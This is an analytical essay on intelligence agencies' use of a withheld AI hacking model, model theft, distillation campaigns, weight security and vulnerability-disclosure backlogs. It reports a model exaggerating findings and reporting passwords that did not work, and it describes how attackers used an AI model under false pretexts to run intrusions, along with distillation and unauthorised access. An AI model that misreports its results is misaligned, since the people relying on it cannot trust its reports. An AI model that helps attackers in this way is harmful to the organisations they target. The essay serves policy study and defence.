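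The engineers also bring Anthropic closer to taking part in the hacking, because they adapt a model to hackers' needs rather than just selling a general tool. This is true even if they never see a live target. Anthropic's terms for defence customers had allowed offensive cyber operations since at least January 2026, so the reported work does not necessarily break any promise it made to the government. The work fits less well with Glasswing, which Anthropic publicly presented as a defensive programme. The NSA's offensive work would exceed that stated purpose if it relied on Glasswing access, but might not if it fell under a separate contract.

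### Who oversees secret use

American law requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The committees could ask the NSA which missions used Mythos, what flaws it found, and what the agency did with them. But members can't publish the answers, and they can only ask about activities they know about.

Warner's remark illustrates both the strength and the weakness of this oversight. The senator learned of the tests from the head of the NSA and mentioned them in public when neither the agency nor Anthropic would comment. But if the anonymous official is right, Warner, one of the best-informed members of Congress, misunderstood something as basic as whether the model had broken in or only found ways to do so. Committees with few technical staff depend heavily on how an agency describes its own work.

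Attacks may be reported to a different congressional committee than spying is. The NSA spies and Cyber Command disrupts or destroys targets, but Rudd leads both and their staff work closely together. The defence secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of certain sensitive military cyber operations. That duty depends on the operation and its risks, not on whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. The president must approve covert action in writing and report it to the intelligence committees, but the statutory definition of covert action excludes ordinary spying.

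NSA lawyers and compliance staff can review a plan before it goes ahead. They apply Executive Order 12333 on intelligence and rules approved by the attorney general that protect information about Americans. Under the order, the NSA needs no court warrant to hack a foreigner abroad for intelligence, so its lawyers can approve the use of Mythos against a Chinese ministry without a judge seeing the case. Whether the developer meant the model for defence is a contractual question and may not determine whether the agency can use it this way.

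The NSA's inspector general can investigate after the fact. The office can demand records and interview staff, and it publishes an unclassified summary of its work twice a year. It is probably the best placed of these bodies to check compliance with the reported clause on Americans' data, because it can compare the contract with logs that Anthropic cannot read. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump removed more than a dozen from other agencies at once.

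Anthropic's engineers could also report misuse. Federal law allows employees of intelligence contractors to take an urgent concern to an inspector general and, through that office, to Congress. An engineer who saw the NSA use Mythos on Americans' data could lawfully report it this way. A complaint that the agency should tell Microsoft about a flaw would be much weaker, since keeping a flaw secret is legal.

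### What other states have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The group used a model on general sale, giving it false reasons for the work, and did not need a withheld one.

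The model exaggerated what it had found and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to confirm its account. The attribution to China rests mostly on the company's word, but the attackers' traffic ran through its own servers, so it was in a good position to describe what they did.

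Earlier evidence shows states using AI for more modest tasks. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI said they had closed the accounts of hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, who had mainly used AI models for research, translation and simple coding. Google reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had tried its Gemini models, with Iranian groups the heaviest users, and that the models had saved the groups time without giving them new abilities. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that queried an open-weight Chinese model as it ran, and linked the malware with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence.

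Most of these cases became public because the hackers used services that somebody else could monitor. If a Chinese agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no account to close, and Anthropic likewise has no logs of the NSA's use. The published cases therefore overrepresent hackers who relied on American companies' hosted models, and are a poor guide to which states use AI most.

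Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts also had access to Mythos, through the AI Security Institute. The institute studies the dangers of AI models, so its access is not evidence that GCHQ has used Mythos to spy.

### Defence, spying and the argument from rivals

Anthropic withheld Mythos so that defenders could fix software before attackers had an equivalent. If one state's spies use that time to break into foreign networks, the restriction gives that state a weapon that its rivals and most of the world's defenders lack. Supporters of the NSA's access answer that spying on adversaries is legal under American law, that no treaty bans peacetime espionage, and that China and Russia would do the same. A recently departed senior official told the New York Times that shutting down the use of Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

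Without Mythos, the NSA would lose an advantage of some months but keep most of its ability to spy. It would still have its own hackers, its existing exploits and other American models. In June more than 100 security experts and executives told the government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were arguing for the model's return, so they had reason to make it sound ordinary, and Mythos Preview had shown a real lead in writing exploits in tests that spring.

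The comparison with rivals is a stronger argument. The Chinese campaign of 2025 makes it hard to argue that American restraint alone would keep AI out of espionage. American experts also estimate that China's most advanced models are no more than about six months behind America's. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official who studies China, told the New York Times that Chinese officials seem more willing to discuss limits on AI than on nuclear weapons or missile defence. Chinese officials might have less reason to negotiate if the NSA gave up the most advanced models without asking for anything in return.

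The risk to other people who use the same software is a separate question from legality and rivalry. If Mythos finds a flaw that exists only in a system built for one foreign ministry, the NSA can use it with little risk to bystanders. Keeping a flaw in Windows secret would leave Americans exposed too. The reported tests on Microsoft's systems helped defenders if the NSA passed its findings to Microsoft, and added to the agency's stockpile if it did not.

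There is some evidence that the government put spies ahead of civilian defenders. Axios reported that in April the NSA had Mythos but CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, did not. By 7 July CISA was using the model to search government code for serious flaws, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). The delay was at most about eleven weeks. The administration had spent a year reducing CISA's capacity, which may explain the delay better than a plan to favour spying does. The NSA also never had exclusive access, because private companies in Glasswing were using the model to patch their products during the same period.

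On this evidence, Mythos has become an offensive asset as well as a defensive one, but that doesn't by itself defeat the purpose of withholding it. The NSA did use Mythos for defense, and senior officials there argued that without it, flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder to find and fix. The objection to the agency's offensive work is strongest for flaws in widely used software, and there are no public figures on how many of these it has found with Mythos or reported.

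### The NSA as user and judge

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The agency also wants to use such models, and its director, Rudd, commands the military's hackers too. Rudd therefore helps decide when a model is dangerous enough for the government to ask for it first, while leading two organisations that would benefit from that access.

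The government has an incentive to set the threshold low, because each additional covered model could bring it another period of early access. The tests would also give the NSA information that no other user could get. By running a new model on software with flaws it has kept secret, the agency could learn which of those flaws the model is likely to reveal. It could then report them to the vendors, or use them against foreign targets while they still worked. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this, but outsiders would have no way to notice.

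But the NSA also protects the networks that carry American secrets, and when a model finds flaws in them, its defensive staff have good reason to want partners to start patching soon. The NSA also does not control every restriction. The Commerce Department's June letter took away part of the agency's access, which would be odd if Washington had designed the controls to suit the NSA.

Removing the NSA from the tests would waste the government's deepest expertise in hacking. A narrower safeguard would separate the staff who test a model from those who plan operations, and forbid offensive use until the trusted partners have access. The government would lose some weeks of using each new model for spying. The NSA's inspector general could check the agency's logs and tell Congress whether anyone had broken the rule.

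## Theft of models, of access and of unpatched flaws

A government that can't compel a developer or become an approved customer can still resort to theft. China and Russia are in this position with Mythos, since Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from either country. A thief can copy the weights, use the hosted model through someone else's account, train another model on its answers, or take the list of unpatched flaws the model has found.

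| What the thief takes | What the thief gains | How long the gain lasts | What the owner can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model on the thief's own machines, without outside filters or logs | Until equally good models are widely available, recently a matter of months | Nothing |
| Use of the hosted model | The model under whatever filters apply to the account | Until the developer notices | Further use, but not what the thief has already learned |
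| Answers to train on | Part of the model's ability, in a model the thief owns | As long as the copy remains useful | Further copying only |
| List of unpatched flaws | Targets that somebody else paid to find | Until users install patches | Much of it, by warning vendors quickly |

### Stolen government exploits

The most damaging known theft of exploits was from the NSA. The Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's tools in August 2016, and on 14 April 2017 they released EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft after learning of the loss, and Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March, a month before the leak.

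On 12 May the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread worldwide using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit. The White House put the damage at $10 billion.

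Microsoft's patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck and 105 days old when NotPetya did. The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to write it, but many users needed longer to install it. An earlier warning would have ended the agency's use of the exploit and probably prevented much of the damage.

Nobody has publicly established who took the tools. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had taken home up to 50 terabytes of material over two decades. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers. Chinese hackers may have obtained NSA tools without stealing them. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that one group began using variants of the tools in March 2016, months before the first leak, and thought the group might have rebuilt them from attacks it had observed.

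Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had worked on the agency's hacking tools, copied them in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing the collection in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. In an internal review, the CIA estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes and acknowledged that it might never have known about the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the files. Cisco learned from the published documents that a flaw affected more than 300 of its network switch models, and did not have a fix until May.

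Private suppliers have protected their exploits no better. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's files, including exploits for unpatched flaws in Adobe's Flash player. Criminals were using one of these exploits within days, before Adobe could patch the flaw.

### The Trenchant case

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, the division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. Lawfare reports that he had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. Trenchant sold these components only to the US government and selected allies. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contractor's loss at $35 million and the sale price at up to $4 million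 in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million.

In *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, Zetter reports that Williams's lawyer said his client had access to all of Trenchant's products and sold only those he thought least likely to cause harm. Williams could not control how the tools were used once the broker had them. The Treasury found that the broker, Operation Zero, resold them to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). Trenchant had investigated a possible leak before Williams's arrest, and reportedly fired a different employee in early 2025.

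Background checks would probably not have stopped Williams, who had worked in intelligence and ran the business, but a rule that nobody can copy the most valuable files alone might have stopped him.

An iPhone hacking toolkit called Coruna shows how widely such tools can spread. Google first saw a surveillance company's customer using it in February 2025. By July, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians, and by December it had reached criminals who ran Chinese-language gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Particle.news' *Google Details 'Coruna' iPhone Exploit Kit* cites an estimate of roughly 42,000 compromised devices. Vendors had already fixed most of the flaws, so the criminals relied on owners who had not updated their phones.

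Two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna. In *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, Schneier (2026) describes the idea that Coruna leaked through Williams as speculation, and the Justice Department has not named the exploits Williams sold.

### Stealing a list of flaws

A list of unpatched flaws is easier to steal than a model, because it is small and many people need to see parts of it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed in September 2015 that an intruder had been reading its private flaw database for about a year. The intruder had seen 185 private entries, 53 of them for severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53, but the intruder used at least one of the flaws to attack Firefox users. Former Microsoft employees told Reuters in 2017 that hackers had also broken into that company's private flaw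 database in 2013, a breach Microsoft had not disclosed to the public.

A model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them makes the list of unpatched flaws longer. Of the open-source flaws that Project Glasswing had disclosed by 1 September 2026, up to 1,879 had no confirmed patch. A thief who stole the full list would have learned of them all, though many may be of little use to a spy. Anthropic, its partners and hundreds of maintainers hold parts of that list, and the government's planned Gold Eagle clearinghouse would create another collection of flaws.

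The owner of a stolen list of flaws knows what is on it, so it can still warn every vendor at once and ask for the worst flaws to be fixed first. But it has to notice the theft and be willing to give up any flaws it wanted to keep. A developer that collects flaws to have them fixed loses nothing by sending the warning, while an intelligence agency would have to give up the rest of its exploits.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

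In late March 2026, before anyone stole access to Mythos, an error in Anthropic's publishing system left internal documents about the model open to the public, according to *The Zero-Day Monster*, a newsletter article. The documents described a step change in performance. Any spy agency could learn from them which project to watch, about two weeks before the announcement, though they gave no way to use the model.

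The small group that got into the model on the day it was announced met in a private chat on Discord, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group also used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The members had not used the model for cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg, but they were still using it two weeks later.

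In August Anthropic described what may be the same incident. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

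Finding the access took longer than closing it. OpenAI's agents wrote hundreds of Linux exploits in little more than a day, so two weeks of undetected use with enough computing power could give an agency a supply of exploits that lasts for some time. An intruder on a stolen account would probably have to work more slowly to avoid attention. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in cases running from December 2025 to August 2026. This is reassuring about ordinary criminals, but it is weaker evidence about a careful spy, whose activity would look like an approved defender's.

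Developers have a practical reason to store traffic logs. After closing a stolen account, a developer can use the logs to see which flaws the intruder found and report them to the vendors, which undoes some of the harm.

### Distillation by Chinese developers

Most of the known copying has happened through accounts that looked like those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). MiniMax made more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*.

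In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) gives its size as more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so an AI developer looking at one account at a time would see little wrong.

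The dispute became diplomatic in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026)). In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory lists 18 American models, including Fable 5, as sources for two Moonshot models, and that the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encourages distillation without directing it.

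China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation. It said that the United States has no actual evidence, that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that the interval between American and Chinese releases is extremely short (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, in a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre).

The point about timing has some force. Because of the June shutdown, customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3. At the rate of the alleged Alibaba campaign, Moonshot could have collected over 11 million exchanges in that time, so it could have done what it is accused of. But it would have had to train on them quickly, and Fable is unlikely to account for most of what K3 can do. The advisory's longer list of models is a more plausible explanation than the single model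 Kratsios focuses on.

Distillers also got less of Fable's hacking ability than of its other abilities. A weaker model answers the hacking requests that Fable's filters catch, so Moonshot would have had few of Fable's own answers about hacking to copy. K3 beat Fable 5 in one set of front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but government testers found it far behind the best American models at writing exploits. This is consistent with filters protecting an ability from being copied, though K3 might have done badly at exploits for other reasons. But general coding skill also helps a model find flaws, and filters that blocked coding would leave the developer with little to sell.

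Anthropic has tried to make its models' answers less useful for training other models. Fable shows users a summary of its reasoning, and a small model rewrites much of the text Fable produces between steps of a task. When Anthropic tested this by training other models on the altered transcripts, those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, quotes Anthropic's judgment that the defences are "not yet highly robust" against someone determined to get round them.

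The same document treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack, provided the copy improves. An attacker with 24,000 accounts would need less than one transcript from each. Developers can close the accounts, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about suspicious ones. A distiller can also buy records of conversations from other companies that use the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) considers this much harder to stop.

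The law can do little to recover a copied capability. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune that in June export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Sanctions could punish Moonshot, but once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

No theft of a leading developer's withheld weights was publicly known by early December 2026. The closest cases are leaks by people who had received copies. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models.

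The lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and a state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep quiet. The CIA learned of Schulte's theft only when WikiLeaks published the stolen material about a year later. Developers may also keep breaches private. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in early 2023, and the public didn't learn of it until the New York Times reported it more than a year later.

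A model's file size offers limited protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, well below the upper estimate of what Schulte took. Copying that much over the internet unnoticed is harder than carrying it out of a building, so developers limit how fast data can leave their networks.

### Security levels for weights

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues gave the industry a common scale for judging these defences, with five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and level 3 a criminal syndicate or an ordinary insider. Level 4 should stop a routine operation by a leading state, on the scale of a hundred skilled people working for a year with $10 million. Level 5 is for a state's highest-priority operations, with a thousand people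 and up to $1 billion. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach RAND's level 5 at the time without help from the national security community. Developers have since set lower targets. In February 2025 Google DeepMind recommended roughly level 2 for a model that could significantly help with major cyberattacks. Anthropic's standard, roughly level 3, covers attacks by criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers that use new methods. In August 2026 Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently protect its weights against them.

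Anthropic's admission is the best public evidence of how well models are currently protected, because the company had a commercial reason to claim stronger protection. Outsiders can check little of the detail. The company lists ten controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights, but redacted the caveats on six of them.

Critics have doubted whether Anthropic meets even its own security standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the corporate spies the company promises to stop include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run its models. Anthropic's side replies that the standard covers cloud employees who have physical access to the machines but no authority to handle the weights. This leaves out employees who do have that authority, and the public can't tell how many there are.

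A state that wants to build the next model needs the methods developers use to improve their models, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar scale to these methods, which are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

### Does withholding a model attract thieves?

Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's message about Mythos was "effectively a challenge" to outsiders. Such publicity may explain why a group of enthusiasts on Discord was interested in the model, but a state agency would have wanted it anyway.

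The stronger argument that states will try to steal models is that getting the same ability through an account is becoming harder. In its August report, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise for this reason as it tightens customer checks and defends against distillation. Just Security likewise expected the restriction of Mythos to push Chinese developers to catch up by distillation "or any other means".

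But the short customer list is only part of what makes the weights valuable. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview with strong filters to everyone in April, an agency could still have wanted the weights to hack without the filters. Anyone has been able to buy Fable since June, but the weights still give a thief the capabilities the filters block. Only publishing the weights would have removed the reason to steal them, and that would also have given the model to every criminal.

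Withholding a model also makes it harder to distil. The alleged Alibaba campaign ended four days before Fable 5 went on sale, and only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so the campaign must have drawn mainly or entirely on weaker Claude models. Limiting a model to a few hundred customers keeps distillers from collecting millions of its answers, though the best-funded of them may try to steal the weights instead.

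A withheld model would probably be out of date by the end of a year-long operation like those RAND describes. A state would gain more by staying hidden inside the developer's network and copying each new model as it appeared, so an intruder's continued presence is more dangerous than the theft of a single model.

### Do partners and agencies add places to steal from?

They do, but what a thief can take from them depends on what they hold. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview and that a leak "was bound to happen". Suppose each organisation has a 1 percent chance of leaking its access in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so is

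1 − 0.99^*n*

At 1 percent per organisation, the chance is about 40 percent with 50 organisations and about 87 percent with 200. The 1 percent is an assumption, but the chance would also rise steeply with any similar figure. Lindner also inferred that if a Discord group could breach the model, China must already have done so. No public evidence supports this, and the group included a contractor.

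A thief who broke into one of Glasswing's partners would get only hosted access, so adding a bank or a hospital group would probably do little harm compared with the good it could do by fixing flaws. A partner that holds weights poses a greater risk, as Meta and Mistral found, because one dishonest employee can leak them permanently. Nevo and colleagues therefore urged developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems.

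Intelligence agencies want to run the model on their own networks. Most criminals could not reach a copy on the NSA's classified network, and spies abroad would find it harder to reach than one in a commercial data centre. But the network would not keep out the agency's own staff and contractors, who caused several of the worst known losses of secrets from American intelligence. If one of them stole the model, Anthropic would have no way to notice. If the NSA used the model only on Anthropic's servers, a thief inside the agency could take only access to the model and its findings, but the agency would give up its privacy.

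## What happens to the flaws a withheld model finds

A flaw that a withheld model finds stays open until users install a patch. Before they can, someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who then have to write and release a fix. During 2026 flaws piled up at each step. The United States, China and the European Union have programmes or laws that bring some of the reports to state agencies.

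### From finding to installation

Reporting a single flaw can take a lot of work. After Claude found a flaw in Firefox, one Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest version of the browser, and two colleagues checked it again. They then sent Mozilla a description and a patch that Claude had written. By that time, according to Anthropic, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without checking each finding.

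Anthropic has since used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, and has had six outside security firms check the results. The firms try to reproduce each candidate flaw, judge how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by 2 November, and that 94.2 percent were real. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who ask for them.

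A released patch still has to reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that could forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers fixed the library, but a device is safe only after its manufacturer builds the new version into its software and the owner installs it. US civilian agencies now have as little as three days, according to *Policy Pulse*, to patch the most critical flaws that attackers are exploiting, but most private owners have no such deadline.

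### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes the details only after a fix or a deadline. The delay gives the vendor time to write a patch before the details can help attackers, and the deadline limits how long a slow vendor can leave its customers exposed without their knowledge. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make 90 days the usual deadline.

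From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and allowed 30 more for users to install the patch. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. As Silvanovich explains in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), the team now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. It will cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

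Suppose a vendor releases a patch 80 days after the report. Under the old rule, the details could have stayed private until day 110. They now come out on day 90, so users have ten days to install the patch. Under the 60-day rule, they would come out 20 days before the patch.

Silvanovich gives three reasons for the change. AI models make it more likely that attackers will find the same flaw while the vendor is working on a fix. Attackers can also use a model to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details private after the patch protects few people. And Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves no time to negotiate with vendors over each one.

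Anthropic announced its own cut three days later. The deadline is 90 days for reports sent before 1 January 2027, and after that it will be 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 extra days, but the target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also promises a suggested patch where possible and a pace that maintainers can sustain.

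After a patch, Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, a delay that Project Zero has abandoned as meaningless. Project Zero is probably right about state agencies, which can study the patch with a strong model. The delay may still hinder less capable attackers, though less so as good models become cheaper. Project Zero also ignores severity, because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it.

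### Why the backlog grows

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches.

Anthropic's counts for all severities can be compared between May and September. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, preserved the May figures, and the newsletter Policy Pulse gave the September figures.

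| Date in 2026 | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | No known patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 1 September | 2,300 | 421 | 18% | 1,879 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Maintainers released a little over 20 patches a week both before and after 1 September, while Anthropic's reports rose from about 48 a week to more than 300. The real increase may have been larger, because Anthropic removed duplicates from the November total (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

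If *a* reports arrive each week and maintainers fix *f* of the flaws, the number waiting after *t* weeks is

Q(*t*) = Q(0) + (*a* − *f*)*t*

From 22 May to 2 November, Anthropic reported an average of about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23, so the queue grew by roughly 126 a week. If Anthropic had then stopped reporting flaws, maintainers working at the same pace would have needed nearly four years to clear the queue.

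Fewer than 4,458 flaws are actually still waiting to be fixed. Anthropic sent 63 percent of the reports without an independent check, so some will turn out to be wrong. Maintainers may decide that other flaws are not worth fixing, and they sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. None of this explains why the pace of patching stayed flat while the number of reports multiplied.

In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) called the shortage of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for refusing to release details. Anthropic had explained that many reports were still within the 90-day window, that it missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The first explanation no longer applies to the 1,596 reports made before 22 May, which were all more than five months old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, 967 would still have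 had no known patch.

Companies that fix their own code have patched flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the gap exists largely because open-source projects depend on volunteers, who receive their reports from outsiders.

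A shorter deadline doesn't give volunteers more hours to work on fixes. At the average rates above, a strict 30-day limit could make more than 100 unpatched flaws public each week. It might also make maintainers work faster, which is part of its purpose. But vendors warned Project Zero that a harsh deadline could lead them to fix less serious flaws first because those had a date attached, or to give up on meeting the deadline. Project Zero therefore shortened its deadline gradually, over 14 months. Anthropic will reach 30 days a year earlier, although many of the people it reports to have fewer resources.

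So far Anthropic has been reluctant to enforce its deadlines. In June the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after 90 days and 168 more that would reach that point within a month. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some serious flaws were overdue, and gave their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long. Anthropic may have protected users by holding the flaws back, but it also showed maintainers that they could miss the deadline.

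### An unintended stockpile

Anthropic collects flaws to have them fixed and a government stockpiles them for use, but the two look much alike to the owner of a vulnerable server. In both cases an organisation knows a way in that the owner doesn't, and somebody else may find it before the owner does. If others found these flaws at the 5.7 percent a year that RAND measured, they would find about 250 of the 4,458 within a year. At ten times that underlying rate, they would find almost 2,000.

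Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. At least 28,365 were still waiting for a first check, not counting those sent straight to maintainers. Many of these may be false alarms, but Anthropic also holds flaws that it knows are real and has not reported because it lacks the capacity. The deadline starts only when a report goes out, so an unreported flaw can stay secret indefinitely. Slowing reports to suit a maintainer moves the backlog from the maintainer to Anthropic.

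Outsiders can check part of this backlog. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but changing one word of the details would produce a different hash, so when Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can confirm that the company hasn't rewritten it. The ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries in early November. It also lists dates, so VulnCheck could count the overdue findings. The NSA publishes nothing comparable about the flaws it knows of.

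Outsiders can't learn from a ledger about a finding the company leaves out. Anthropic's policy also lets the company depart from its timetable for "a compelling security-related reason", and no outside board reviews that judgment. CEPA argues that a company in this position is acting like a regulator, since it sets the terms on which everyone else learns about flaws.

Anthropic's defensive purpose also protects users less if a government can read the reports while the flaws are still open.

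### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

Glasswing's partners have been free to share findings with regulators and government agencies since May, subject to responsible disclosure norms, as Babu reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, then directed the US Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning for flaws, check the findings, and decide which patches were most urgent.

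The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, on 14 July. The Treasury hosts the programme and manages it with CISA and the Pentagon. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Anyone can submit a flaw there, even anonymously, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI powered vulnerability coordination and remediation platform takes flight*. Officials also planned to use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

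A clearinghouse could reduce the backlog by removing duplicates and false reports before they reach maintainers. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosure, thinks this would be valuable. But she told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the Carnegie Mellon team has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait there for weeks or months. Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, so it could add its own queue ahead of the maintainers'.

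The executive order does not forbid agencies from using Gold Eagle's reports for hacking. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) also notes that the launch announcement does not specify how long findings would stay inside the programme or who could share them. The published descriptions of Gold Eagle leave open whether hackers at the NSA and Cyber Command, both part of the Pentagon, can read the reports.

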